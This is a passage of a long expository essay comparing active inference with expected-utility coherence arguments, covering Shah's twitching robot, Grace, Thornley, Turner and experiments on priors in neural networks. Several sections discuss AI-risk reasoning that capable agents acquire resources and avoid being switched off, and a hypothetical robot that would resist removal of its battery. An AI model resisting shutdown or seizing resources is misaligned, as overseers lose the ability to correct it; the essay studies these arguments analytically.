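Separate daily preferences still can't make him want variety. Suppose his host chooses his drink on the first day, and he wants the other one on the second. His score for the second day doesn't depend on what he drank the day before, so he would have to make the same choice whichever drink the host chose. Preferences over whole histories solve this. They could give a probability of 0.45 each to "tea, then coffee" and "coffee, then tea", and 0.05 each to having the same drink twice. On the second day he would then prefer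 the drink he didn't have on the first by nine to one.

Even preferences over histories of outcomes can't always determine what the agent does, because different actions may lead to the same outcomes. The woman with two boards has this problem if she observes only numbers. But a modeler can define the agent's preferences over its actions as well. To handle rewards that depend on actions, Da Costa and colleagues similarly define a new state that includes the previous state and action.

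With this addition, preferences can reproduce any fixed rule that assigns an action to each history. After every history, the modeler gives the prescribed action a high preferred probability and every other action a very low one. If the gap is larger than all the information the agent could gain in the remaining steps, the agent never does better by breaking the rule. This works if the agent plans one step ahead or uses the recursive scheme. For example, the woman will read even the broken board every morning if her preferences favor that action strongly enough.

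The number of probabilities a modeler has to set grows quickly. For two possible drinks over ten days, with two possible actions on each day in the last row, the numbers are:

| Preferences over | Probabilities to set | Example of what they add |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, the same every day | 1 | Favoring tea |
| Outcomes on each day | 10 | Tea on weekdays, coffee at weekends |
| Whole histories of outcomes | 1,023 | Wanting whichever drink came less recently |
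| The next action, after every history of actions and outcomes | 349,525 | Any fixed rule, whatever its outcomes |

Each addition also makes it harder to predict new behavior from old. If the woman at the station has fixed preferences over sitting and standing, and stays in her seat when the board gives one bit of information, we can infer she prefers sitting by a ratio of at least 2. She should then also ignore a board that gives half a bit. If her ratio is 2.3, she should get up at a station with four equally likely platforms, where the board gives two bits. The description of her preferences can therefore be tested against what she does.

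When preferences are over histories, an agent's drinks on the first nine days don't determine its drink on the tenth. The history that ends in tea and the one that ends in coffee share the same first nine drinks, and the preferences can favor either. For the same reason, some utility function over histories makes a robot that only twitches look optimal. Preferences over actions are even more permissive. In the construction for arbitrary rules, the list of preferences is a copy of the rule, so writing it down requires already knowing what the agent will do.

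A modeler can avoid some of this by restricting the preferences. For example, "Prefer whichever drink you didn't have yesterday" is a preference over histories, but it takes one sentence to state and predicts the agent's choice on every day after the first. Those predictions come from the stated preference, though, not from the rule that the agent minimizes expected free energy.

### A universal description

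*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* claims more broadly that any reinforcement-learning agent behaves like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences, provided three assumptions hold. The agent and its environment must change together as a random process, there must be countably many possible courses of events, and a detailed enough description of the environment must determine everything the agent senses and does.

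The proof starts with the probability that the agent takes a course of action a, given its history h. The negative logarithm of this probability splits into four terms. One is the log probability of the agent's observations given the state of the environment, and another is the log probability of its actions given the state and the observations. Under the last assumption both probabilities are 1, so both terms are zero. The other two terms make up expected free energy:

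-ln P(a|h) = E[ln P(s|a, h) - ln P(s, o|h)]

Here s is a whole course of events, o is a whole course of observations, and E is an average over what happens if the agent takes action a. The less likely the agent is to take an action, the higher that action's expected free energy. This holds for every agent that meets the assumptions, whatever it does.

In the proof, P(s, o|h) is the probability of each course of events given the agent's history, averaged over the actions the agent might take. Da Costa and colleagues interpret it as the agent's preferences. Suppose a darts player aims at the bullseye and hits it on one throw in ten. On this definition, her preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to missing. Most people would say she wants to hit it and isn't very good at darts, but the formula can't separate what she wants from how well she throws.

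The universal version also loses part of the curiosity term. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations given the state of the environment, so it is always zero if the state determines what the agent observes. Champion and colleagues describe a similar feature of a 2023 derivation by Friston and colleagues. Friston and colleagues call the ambiguity term redundant for systems without random fluctuations, but keep it in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous situations.

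## The parallel objection to expected-utility coherence arguments

Da Costa and colleagues' proof derives an agent's preferences from whatever the agent does, and it has an older counterpart in expected utility theory. In that theory, a rational agent assigns every possible outcome a number, its utility, and takes the action with the highest average utility. Some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that any sufficiently capable machine will behave this way, and that we should fear it for that reason. Critics answer that any behavior fits some utility function, so we can't use the claim to predict what the machine will do.

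### The coherence argument

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives the example of a woman who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. She would pay a little to swap her apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple. If each swap costs a cent, she ends up with her original apple and three cents less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. No utility function fits her preferences, because an apple would need a higher utility than itself.

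John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's choices between gambles maximize expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. Completeness means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like those in the fruit example. Independence means that someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water. Continuity rules out options that are infinitely better or worse than others.

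*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) describes how people use coherence arguments to warn about AI. If humans could spot an inconsistency that left a superintelligent agent worse off, the agent could spot it too and would probably have fixed it. So the agent will look to us like an expected-utility maximizer. Many people think such maximizers are dangerous, because acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would help with almost any goal.

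### A robot that only twitches

Shah objects to the last step. An agent's policy specifies the action it would take after every possible history. For any agent, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if its policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 1 at every step, which is the most it could get, so it maximizes expected utility. A similar construction assigns a utility of 1 to the exact history the agent produces and 0 to every other.

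This works even for a robot that only twitches, an agent that always takes whichever option has the label "A", and an agent that acts at random. None of them has a goal in the ordinary sense, and it is hard to say what exploiting them would mean. Shah thinks such an agent could even be intelligent, since it might predict the future very accurately but never use its predictions to choose an action.

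One commenter on the post calls the construction the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the joke about a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. Another notes that it needs a fix if the agent's actions can end its run early. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at the third of ten steps. Following the policy gives it a utility of 3, but a robot that doesn't switch itself off and otherwise follows the policy gets 9, so following the policy is no longer optimal. The fix is to give an agent no utility from its first departure from the policy onwards, which leaves the second robot with 2.

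Shah claims only that "this agent maximizes expected utility" does not imply "this agent pursues a goal". He still thinks people are likely to build machines that have goals, but he bases this on facts about people rather than on a theorem.

The construction always works, even though the four conditions seem to exclude some behavior. Three of the four impose little constraint when someone only watches an agent act in a world without chance. There are no gambles to compare, and the observer can always rank the history that happened above those that didn't. Even the woman with the fruit can be counted as consistent if holding an apple after three swaps is a different outcome from holding one at the start. Shah later found that *Rational preference*, a philosophical paper on decision theory, already contained most of his technical point. The paper calls distinguishing outcomes in this way "fine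 individuation" and warns that it could make the conditions trivial. It proposes asking people whether they really meant to distinguish the outcomes.

### The robot in active inference

The twitching robot seems easy to translate into active inference. Suppose its preferences assign probability 0.99 to feeling itself twitch and 0.01 to feeling itself keep still. If it knows what each action will feel like and learns nothing from either, twitching has an expected free energy of 0.01 nats and keeping still has 4.6, so the robot twitches.

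The translation produces a different robot, though. Suppose each robot has a battery that lasts for two twitches, and it can recharge the battery by keeping still for one step. Shah's robot twitches twice and stops working. Over ten steps, that plan would give the active inference robot a total expected free energy of 36.9, because it would feel still for eight of them. Recharging after every second twitch lets it twitch seven times and lowers the total to 13.9, so it recharges. It would presumably also resist someone who tried to remove the battery.

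Shah draws the same distinction in reply to a reader who worried that the twitching robot might seize resources to keep itself going. A superintelligent agent that tried to maximize its twitching would be a threat, he says, but motor controls connected to a random number generator would not. Standard prior preferences describe the dangerous robot, because they are about outcomes that the robot plans to bring about.

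To get the harmless robot, a modeler has to define preferences over actions. If the modeler assigns a probability of 0.99 to sending the twitch signal, whether or not anything moves, then sending it ten times has a total surprisal of about 0.1 nats, and the robot has no reason to recharge. Preferences of this kind can reproduce any fixed rule, but only if the modeler writes the rule into them.

### Where the two theories differ

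Both objections rely on a part of the theory that its users can choose, but the two theories attach it to different things.

| | Expected utility | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Free part | The utility function | The preference distribution, P(o\|C) |
| What it usually ranges over | In Shah's construction, whole histories and actions | Outcomes or states at each step |
| What else affects the choice | Beliefs about what actions lead to | The same beliefs, plus a bonus for information |
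| What the theory still excludes | No observed behavior, but some combinations of choices between gambles | Ignoring information when two plans have the same outcomes |

The bonus for information can make even the twitching robot stop. Suppose that by keeping still it could read a display showing which of 100 equally likely things is true, and that it had no preference about the answer. The information is worth 4.605 nats, slightly more than the 4.595 it would lose by not twitching, so it keeps still. This can't happen with Shah's utility function, because the robot gains nothing by doing anything other than what it does.

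The difference is clearest when an agent has no preferences between outcomes. An expected-utility maximizer then has no reason to choose one action over another, while an active inference agent still explores. A maximizer can value information too, but only for its effect on later choices or because its utility function includes it.

The two frameworks also differ in how they account for random behavior. An expected-utility maximizer that is indifferent between twitching and staying still can twitch 70 percent of the time, but its utilities don't explain why the rate is 70 percent rather than 20. If an active inference agent samples its plans with probability proportional to exp(-G), its preferences help determine the rate. With preferences of 0.7 for twitching and 0.3 for staying still, and nothing to learn, it twitches exactly 70 percent of the time.

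The two objections match only if a modeler lets prior preferences range over histories and actions. With its standard preferences, active inference assumes that the agent seeks certain outcomes but leaves open which ones. Shah argues that coherence does not justify this assumption.

### When the description is worth using

Ronny Fernandez accepts that a utility function fits the twitching robot but denies that this settles what people mean by a goal. On his account, a system seems to pursue a goal if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximizing expected utility. One can usually predict a chess program better by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code. A program that predicts the twitching robot only needs to print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that models the whole world, compares the consequences of every possible movement and picks the best one under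 a made-up utility function would be much longer and no more accurate.

This reply also applies to active inference with little change. Computing expected free energy is a roundabout way of predicting a robot that always twitches. It is more useful for the robot with the battery, because if someone fits a battery that lasts five twitches, we can predict from the robot's preferences that it will now recharge after the fifth.

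Shah had already considered a similar account of goals and objected that whether a system counts as having goals may depend more on the observer than on the system. For example, some of his relatives can best predict a laptop by imagining that it wants something, but that is no reason to worry that it will take over the world. This objection applies less to Fernandez's test using the shortest program, which depends on the choice of programming language rather than on what a particular person knows. Fernandez says this choice can change the comparison only by a fixed amount.

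### Coherence as a force

Grace (2021) makes two objections to Shah's argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. First, the argument is about what coherence logically implies, while people who worry about AI want to know what is probable, and a consideration can make some behavior much less likely without ruling it out. Second, an agent whose behavior looks coherent may still be incoherent internally.

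She compares two parked cars. In one, the couple are enjoying sitting there, while in the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument. A twitching robot might likewise have conflicting preferences, and it might stop twitching once it sorts them out.

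Her more realistic example is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. Some utility function fits this sequence. But if the assistant cares about money and gym access, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change.

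Grace expects such reforms to make agents more consistent versions of what they already were. An agent that is indifferent to swapping a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, rather than come to value one exact sequence of swaps. Since inconsistency wastes effort, a more consistent agent will usually push harder towards its goals. Pressure to become consistent can also come from the people who build the agent or from competition with more consistent agents.

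She does not claim that this force is strong. People still behave inconsistently in well-known gambling experiments after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. According to AI Impacts, an agent changes itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, wants to avoid the loss by becoming coherent, and can alter its own preferences.

This force has much less to act on in active inference. P(o|C) gives every outcome a single probability, so no distribution over fruit can represent the circular preferences of the woman with the fruit. An agent that already fits the theory has no circular preferences to remove. Grace's force could explain how an agent comes to have such a distribution, but not how a twitching robot that already has one would come to want something else.

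In the few active inference designs that learn their preferences, learning may even turn a habit into a goal without making it any more sensible. Suppose a robot sets its preferences by counting what it has sensed, starting with one imaginary count for twitching and one for keeping still. After 98 twitches, its preference for twitching is 99/100. The robot began twitching for no reason, but its learned preference now makes twitching optimal.

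Shah and Grace found in the comments on Grace's post that they disagreed less than it seemed. Shah accepts that an agent which weakly has goals has a reason to pursue them more consistently. He doubts the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. Grace agrees that the force probably does not exist for agents without goals. Active inference skips this step, because anyone who uses the standard formula has already given the agent a preference distribution.

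### What counts as a preference

Richard Ngo thinks Grace's post leaves the main problem unsolved. In a comment on it, he distinguishes "behavioural" expected-utility maximization, which defines an agent's utilities entirely by what it does, from a version that refers to something inside the agent. The behavioral version applies to any agent, so it can't identify the ones with goals. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but she describes a preference as a tendency to favor certain outcomes, which is also behavioral. Ngo says nobody yet knows what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer.

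Ngo compares utility to the health points of characters in a video game. We can prove theorems about health points within the game, and real people have something like them, since enough damage kills us. But someone designing an artificial liver would learn nothing from being told to maximize its health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replies that a proof that doctors should treat patients as if they had health points would still be a great advance. Ngo agrees that such a proof could help doctors decide whom to treat first, but not how to treat anyone.

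In active inference, Ngo's objection applies fully to Da Costa and colleagues' universal description, which defines preferences by what the agent and its environment do. It applies much less to Torresan and colleagues' agents, because their preferences are a list of numbers in a program. Anyone can read that list before the agents move, and changing it changes where they try to go. Animals are a harder case, because if a brain only behaves "as if" it had a generative model, as Friston puts it, there may be no separate list of preferences to find.

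### Restricting what preferences are about

A common reply to Shah is that utilities should depend only on the state of the world, not on the agent's actions or the path that led there. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) takes this approach. In its setting, the current state and action fully determine the next state, and the agent's values concern the state at some final time.

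With this restriction, coherence rules out some behaviour. Suppose a man leaves his office and can end the evening at home or in the pub. He walks towards home as far as the bridge, then turns around and goes to the pub. If he cares only about where he ends up and about keeping the walk short, he has wasted part of the walk. But the same walk is coherent if his preferences can cover the whole route, because he may have wanted to see the bridge.

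But the restriction also rules out reasonable preferences. Grace mentions someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This is not a money pump, because she wanted to have been to Paris. Shah accepts that utilities over states make the theory less empty, but he asks why we should assume that an AI has them. A good answer, such as that people will train it to produce certain results, already gives a reason to expect the goals that the coherence argument was supposed to prove.

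Active inference has a similar restriction, since its preferences are normally defined over outcomes or states. This excludes behavior that Shah's construction allows, such as choosing tea today only because one drank coffee yesterday. But modelers adopt the restriction by convention and can drop it without changing the formula for G, so Shah's question can't be answered from the formula either.

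The choice also affects what one can predict about an agent with unknown preferences. Suppose a robot can go left or right and then press one of three buttons. The buttons on the left all open the same room, while those on the right open three other rooms. If we assign each room an independent random utility, each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the robot's favorite, so it goes right with probability 3/4. If we instead assign the utilities to whole histories, there are three possible histories on each side, so the probability is 1/2.

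Alex Turner has proved theorems of the first kind, which show that most reward functions over states favor keeping more options open. In a comment on Shah's post, he notes that the twitching robot's reward function still exists but is atypical. The calculation with the rooms is the same in active inference if the four preferred probabilities come from random utilities and neither direction offers more information. So even if the theory doesn't determine the agent's preferences, an observer may be able to predict some of its behavior, as long as the preferences are about a small number of outcomes.

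### Training as a source of goals

Yudkowsky renewed the dispute in a 2026 comment on Shah's post, writing that the objection does not account for how the argument works in practice. If training grades an AI on its results, an AI that trades in circles will get low grades. Animals likewise can't keep wasting energy by running in circles. One can imagine an AI that overwhelmingly prefers a history full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference.

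Another commenter replied that the argument then has two parts. The first gives a reason to think the agent cares about outcomes, and the second shows that a highly competent agent that cares about them will behave dangerously. Coherence helps only with the second part, and Yudkowsky's appeal to training belongs to the first. The commenter thinks the appeal is sound and expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but says no theorem guarantees it.

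The same commenter imagines a class of teenagers playing at a stock market with pretend money. They don't care about getting rich and only want the prices to show funny numbers, so nobody takes the easy profits. A third participant answers that these players would soon run out of money, leaving a market of players who trade coherently. Both can be right, because the game selects for coherent traders without giving the teenagers a reason to want pretend money.

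This reply to Shah carries over to active inference more directly than the others. Training or natural selection can favor some preference distributions over others, just as it can favor some utility functions. Friston and colleagues make this point when they trace an animal's priors to its evolution. In both theories, how the agent came about then determines its goals, and the mathematics of choice describes how it pursues them.

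### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the coherence argument at an earlier point. He examined the theorems people cite for it and argues that none of them proves that an agent must either act like an expected-utility maximizer or risk choosing a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, does not involve dominated strategies.

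The complete class theorem does mention dominated strategies, but Thornley points out that it assumes the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Without completeness, no single set of numbers represents how bad each result is, so a decision rule cannot be plotted as a point on the graph of risks, and the proof cannot draw its separating line. The theorem therefore cannot show that an agent must have complete preferences.

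An agent can have incomplete preferences without being confused. Suppose a woman has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding €1,000 a year to the Lisbon offer would make her prefer it. If the extra money still leaves her with no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

Thornley argues that she can avoid a money pump with a simple policy of never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. Suppose she holds the Lisbon offer and swaps it for Oslo, since she doesn't prefer Lisbon. Without the policy, she might then swap Oslo for the Lisbon job at €1,000 less, since she doesn't prefer Oslo to that either, and end up with something strictly worse than what she started with. With the policy, she keeps the Oslo job, which doesn't go against any of her preferences.

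Johan Gustafsson, whose book defends money-pump arguments, objects that she has no reason to follow this policy. When she makes the second choice, the original Lisbon offer is gone, and the reduced one is no worse than Oslo. Thornley replies that he doesn't need to show that the policy is rational, only that an advanced machine could plausibly follow it. Another critic compares his agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley says a rock is the wrong example because one can describe it as indifferent between all options, and an agent indifferent to everything has complete preferences.

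The complete class theorem takes the loss function as given, so it can't show that an agent must have wants or that those wants are arbitrary.

Active inference assumes completeness too. P(o|C) gives every outcome a probability, and any two probabilities are either equal or one is larger. The Lisbon job at full pay must have a higher probability than the same job at €1,000 less, so Oslo can tie with at most one of them. No distribution over the three jobs can therefore represent the gap in the woman's preferences. A distribution over histories could reproduce her choices, which depend on what she has turned down, but it would attribute to her a ranking she lacks.

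### The theorem as a foundation for decision theory

Thornley treats the complete class theorem as one of several results that don't prove what people want them to prove. Abram Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, considers it the best foundation for Bayesian decision theory. Money pumps show what would happen to an inconsistent agent in imaginary games against someone who wants its money, and Demski sees no reason why an agent that cares about consequences should change its real decisions because of imaginary ones. The complete class theorem is about the decision the agent actually faces, and the agent gains from applying it, whereas a money pump would exploit the agent. In his example, which works like the gardener's sheet, someone planning to take a safe but mediocre action can see, without a prior, that tossing a coin between two other actions is better whatever the truth is.

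Demski also tries to remove assumptions that a foundation should not need. The usual theorem assumes a likelihood, which is already a probability. He drops it by including observation errors in the state, so that "zero degrees with a correct thermometer" and "zero degrees with a faulty one" are different states. He also replaces the numerical loss function with a ranking of actions within each world, then recovers the numbers from conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. But the theorem still requires the ranking, which describes what the agent would prefer if it knew which world it was in.

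He then points out that the proof still works if the worlds are replaced with people, each of whom ranks the options available to a group. If no other option would make someone better off without making anyone worse off, then the group's choice maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The weights take the place of the prior, but they represent how much each person counts rather than a forecast. No weights can make the group choose an option that every member considers worse than an available alternative, just as no prior can make an agent choose an option that is worse in every state than an available alternative.

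The commenter jessicata objects that the theorem only rationalizes a choice and does not show how anyone arrived at it. Her example is Nash bargaining, a procedure that picks the option with the highest product of two people's gains. Suppose two sisters can divide some furniture in ways worth (9, 1), (6, 6) or (1, 9) to them. The products are 9, 36 and 9, so they choose (6, 6). That division also maximizes a weighted sum of their gains if the first sister's weight is between 3/8 and 5/8 and the two weights sum to 1, but the sisters used no weights. She adds that the same criticism applies to Bayesianism, since a prior that makes someone's behavior optimal may have had no part in producing it. Demski replied that he basically agreed.

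## Whether evidence can fix an agent's prior preferences

Suppose a man crosses the street on his way to work, and a theorist says he did so because he has a prior preference for the far pavement. This explains nothing unless there is some reason besides the crossing to believe he has that preference.

Hohwy applies this lesson to priors in general. He accepts that one can tell a "just-so" story about anyone by finding out what she believes and then assigning her whatever priors would lead to that belief. He says researchers are less likely to do this if they have evidence for a prior apart from what it explains.

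One of Hohwy's examples is the expectation that light comes from above. A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, but looks like a hollow when turned upside down. The prior would be a poor explanation of this effect if the effect were the only evidence for it. But Hohwy cites separate evidence for this prior, and for the priors that objects move slowly and that other people are looking at us.

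These three priors are forecasts, but preferences can have independent support too. If the man also picks the shaded table at a café and burns easily, he probably crossed the street to get out of the sun, and we can predict that he won't cross on a cloudy day. Evidence for a preference can come from behavior, as long as it includes more than the behavior we are trying to explain. It can also come from what a body needs to survive or, for a program like Torresan and colleagues' agents, from reading the code.

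### Simplicity

Beren Millidge argued in 2020 that one can judge a principle even if no observation could refute it. His example is Hamilton's principle, also called the principle of least action. Physicists use a formula called a Lagrangian to calculate the action of each path an object might take. They can derive the object's motion from a Lagrangian, or they can observe the motion and work out a Lagrangian that fits. Since any motion presumably fits some Lagrangian, no observation could refute the principle itself.

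Millidge then makes up a "Principle of Prime Action", under which objects move so that their action is a prime number. Nobody could refute this either, because for any motion there is a Lagrangian that makes the action prime. But he expects, without having done the calculation, that these Lagrangians would be much more complicated than the usual ones. To make the comparison exact, he suggests measuring the length of the program that specifies the laws of physics under each principle. We should then reject a principle that needs much longer programs than its rivals.

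The same test can compare preferences. Suppose a man drinks tea on 90 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the other ten. A theorist could give him a separate preference for each morning, which reproduces the record exactly but takes 100 bits to write down. Or she could give him a single preference of 0.9 for tea. Recording which mornings he had coffee then takes about 47 bits, and the number 0.9 takes about three more. The second description is about half as long, and it also predicts what he will drink the next morning.

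Simplicity can't always decide between explanations, however. A taste for tea and a habit of drinking it each take one number to describe, so they are equally simple. Another explanation is that the man prefers coffee by nine to one but picks each drink with a probability inversely proportional to his preference for it. This also has him drinking tea 90 percent of the time, and it takes only a few more words to describe. Most people would dismiss it, but they would be assuming that people tend to choose what they want.

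### Priors inside a neural network

Finding a prior inside the agent, as a physical quantity that one could measure and change, would be better evidence for it. Isomura and colleagues looked for such a quantity in a class of model neural networks that they call canonical. These networks have a middle layer, which receives sensory input and feeds back on itself, and an output layer, which determines the network's actions.

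They make three assumptions about these networks. A neuron adds up its inputs, weighted by the strengths of its connections, and passes the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Activity and connection strengths both change in whatever direction reduces the same cost function. Finally, a chemical signal adjusts learning after the network receives the results of its actions.

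Integrating the equation for how a neuron's activity changes gives a cost function. Separately, a variational free energy is derived from a generative model in which every hidden state, observation and decision is either 0 or 1. The two formulas match term by term, apart from a remainder that becomes negligible as observations accumulate.

A single neuron shows why they match. The woman with the thermometer gave herself a 10 percent chance of fever, and her thermometer reads high for 90 percent of people with a fever and 20 percent of people without one. Suppose a neuron receives 1 for a high reading and 0 for a normal one, its connection has strength 3.58, and its threshold adds -4.28. After a high reading the total is -0.69, which the sigmoid turns into 1/3. After a normal reading the total is -4.28, which becomes 0.014. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities of fever.

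The neuron's threshold has two parts. One part, -2.08, depends on how accurate the thermometer is. The other, -2.20, is the woman's prior log odds, ln(0.1/0.9). If she had started at even odds, this part would be zero, and a high reading would produce an activity of 0.82.

| In the network | In the free energy |
|---|---|
| Activity of the middle layer | Beliefs about hidden states |
| Activity of the output layer | Beliefs about decisions |
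| Connection strengths | Learned beliefs about what causes observations, how states change and which decisions to make |
| Part of each firing threshold | Log prior probabilities of states and decisions |
| Chemical signal that adjusts learning | Risk |

The priors in the thresholds are forecasts about states and habits of decision, not preferences. Isomura and colleagues write that preferences are implicit in the risk function. This can be any function that gives a number between 0 and 1 for how badly things have gone. The network multiplies part of its learning in the output layer by 1 minus twice the risk, so it strengthens the connections behind its recent decisions when the risk is 0 and weakens them when the risk is above 0.5.

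In their simulations, a network started at the left of a maze and had to reach the right edge within 20,000 steps. It received the 11-by-11 block of cells around it as input and chose four moves at a time. The researchers set the risk at 0 if the network had moved far enough to the right over a certain period, 0.45 if it had moved right but not far enough, and 0.55 if it hadn't moved right at all. The multipliers were therefore 1, 0.1 and -0.1. At first the network moved at random and ran out of time, but with training it learned to reach the edge.

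Isomura and colleagues then changed the thresholds that encode the prior over decisions. By default, decisions that began with a move to the right had a quarter of the prior probability. When they raised this to about 35 percent, the network did better early in training but later kept selecting moves to the right even when it was approaching a wall. They also estimated the network's prior over decisions from its average activity and used the estimate to predict how it would learn in new mazes.

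For that prediction, they assumed they already knew the risk function. The simulations therefore show that one can recover a network's habits from its activity if one already knows its preferences. If they had set the risk to reward moving left, the network would have learned to go left under the same equations, and the match with free energy would have been just as exact.

### Whether the theorem does the work

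Isomura and colleagues present their result as an instance of the complete class theorem, but they derive it "without reference to the complete class theorem". The theorem leaves the form of the generative model open, so the result comes from restricting the networks to one class. The sigmoid matters most because it converts the logarithm of odds into a probability, which is why the neuron in the fever example gives the Bayesian answer.

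For networks with a different activation function, they rely on the complete class theorem, which they say guarantees that some pair of generative model and cost function exists, but this doesn't rule anything out if both can vary.

They also concede that after enough training some shared cost function always exists, because one can join a formula for current activity to a different formula for learning. They call this "a mathematical truism". Their claim is stronger because it requires the two formulas to match. One can then use the neurons' responses to predict how their connections should change, and experiments can show that the prediction is wrong.

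### Tests on living neurons

*Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015) reported that neurons grown in a dish can learn to tell apart two hidden signals that reach them mixed together. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, asked whether such neurons respond as an ideal Bayesian observer would. Both studies compared the theory with responses the researchers had already recorded.

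In a later experiment, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) made predictions in advance. *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* describes how they grew cortical neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, and 32 of the electrodes delivered pulses that depended on them. Half of these electrodes followed the first source 75 percent of the time and the second source 25 percent of the time, and the other half did the reverse. The neurons' task was like separating the voices of two people talking at once. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others to the second.

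The researchers estimated the thresholds and initial connection strengths from the first ten sessions. Without using any further recordings, they then calculated how the connections would change over the next 90 sessions if learning followed gradient descent on free energy. Across 30 experiments, the error in the predicted strengths stayed below 4 percent, and they report predicting more than 80 percent of the responses in the last session.

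The researchers estimated the connection strengths by fitting the same network model to the electrode recordings, so this comparison partly tests the model against itself. The prediction of the responses is better evidence, because the electrodes measured the responses directly.

The researchers also used drugs to change the neurons' excitability. In their model, more excitable neurons have a higher prior probability that a source is on. Simulated networks learned poorly when this prior was 0.8 or 0.2 instead of the correct 0.5. Real neurons also learned poorly with bicuculline, which makes them more excitable, and with diazepam, which makes them less excitable.

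This comes close to what Hohwy asks for, because the drugs also changed the neurons' overall firing rate, which is evidence about their excitability separate from how well they learned. But many kinds of interference could impair learning, so the drug results support the model less than the numerical predictions do.

*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review of such experiments, calls the 2023 study the most direct evidence yet that cultured neurons perform this kind of inference. But the study is evidence only about forecasts, since the neurons could not affect the sources and the model includes no preferences for them.

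To identify preferences in the same way, researchers would have to measure the risk signal. Isomura and colleagues suggest in the 2022 paper that dopamine may carry this signal in the brain, and that researchers could infer an animal's risk function from how its connections change. If certain outcomes regularly led an animal to strengthen the connections behind its last decision, that would be evidence that it prefers those outcomes. Researchers could collect this evidence before seeing the choices they want to explain.

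### Learning preferences from an expert

Researchers usually have only an agent's behavior as evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the agent's rewards from that behavior. The problem has no unique solution (it is ill-posed) because many reward functions make the same behavior optimal.

Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, propose a way to learn an active inference agent's preferences from an expert. They record what the expert observes at each step and train a network to predict the expert's next observation from the current one. The network's predictions then serve as a new agent's preferences. At each step, the new agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the network had assigned to its current observation, plus a bonus for gaining information.

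They tested the method on three standard control problems, using already trained programs as the experts and 5,000 pairs of successive observations as the data. In the problem of the car in the valley, agents with a fixed preference for the goal learned little, because the car first has to move away from it. Agents with learned preferences did much better, since the expert's record includes backing up. Learned preferences also sped up learning in a second problem, balancing a pole on a cart. The information bonus made no significant difference.

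Shin and colleagues also compared their method with behavioral cloning, which copies the expert's actions. The two methods did about equally well with the car, and cloning did better with the pole. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only fairly simple problems and that learning was unstable.

They claim that their method makes inverse reinforcement learning well-posed. It does give a unique answer, but only by defining the expert's preferences as whatever the expert is likely to observe next. Suppose a woman walks to the bus stop every morning and takes the bus to work. By this definition, when she is at home she prefers to be at the bus stop next, and when she is at the bus stop she prefers to be on the bus. If the bus company closed the route, an agent with these preferences would still go to the bus stop, while the woman would look for another way to work.

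The method therefore doesn't separate final goals from instrumental ones, and it doesn't need to if the aim is to do what the expert did in the same surroundings. Learning what the woman ultimately wants requires seeing what she does when her usual route is closed or when she has a day off.

The method also turns an expert's failures into preferences, as Da Costa and colleagues' universal description does with the darts player's misses.

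### Fitting preferences to choices

Computational psychiatry uses mathematical models to describe how patients and healthy people differ. A researcher records a person's choices in a task and finds the model parameters that make those choices most probable. Isomura and colleagues use the term "computational phenotyping" for inferring the priors that best explain a person's responses, assuming the person is an ideal Bayesian. They suggest that researchers could use this method to estimate the unusual priors that may underlie hallucinations and delusions.

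Preferences are hard to estimate from choices because a stronger preference can produce the same choices if the agent has less confidence in its plans, which is called lower precision. Suppose the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to exp(-γG), where G is the plan's expected free energy and γ is the precision. A woman chooses between two slot machines that give different prizes, and she picks the left one 80 percent of the time. She may prefer its prize by four to one and have a precision of 1, or prefer it by sixteen to one and have a precision of 0.5. A psychiatrist would want to know whether she cares little about the prizes or has little confidence in her choices, but no number of such choices could distinguish the two.

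Active inference offers a solution because the value of information in G doesn't depend on preferences. Suppose the researcher adds a display to the right-hand machine that gives the woman one bit of information she has no preference about. She should then pick the left machine 67 percent of the time if her precision is 1, and 74 percent if it is 0.5. By a rough calculation, 160 choices would be enough to distinguish the two precisions.

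This solution assumes that the woman values information exactly as much as the theory predicts. If she also enjoys watching displays, or finds them annoying, the estimate of her precision will be wrong. The researcher could add a parameter for how much the woman likes displays, but would then need another experiment to tell the two explanations apart.

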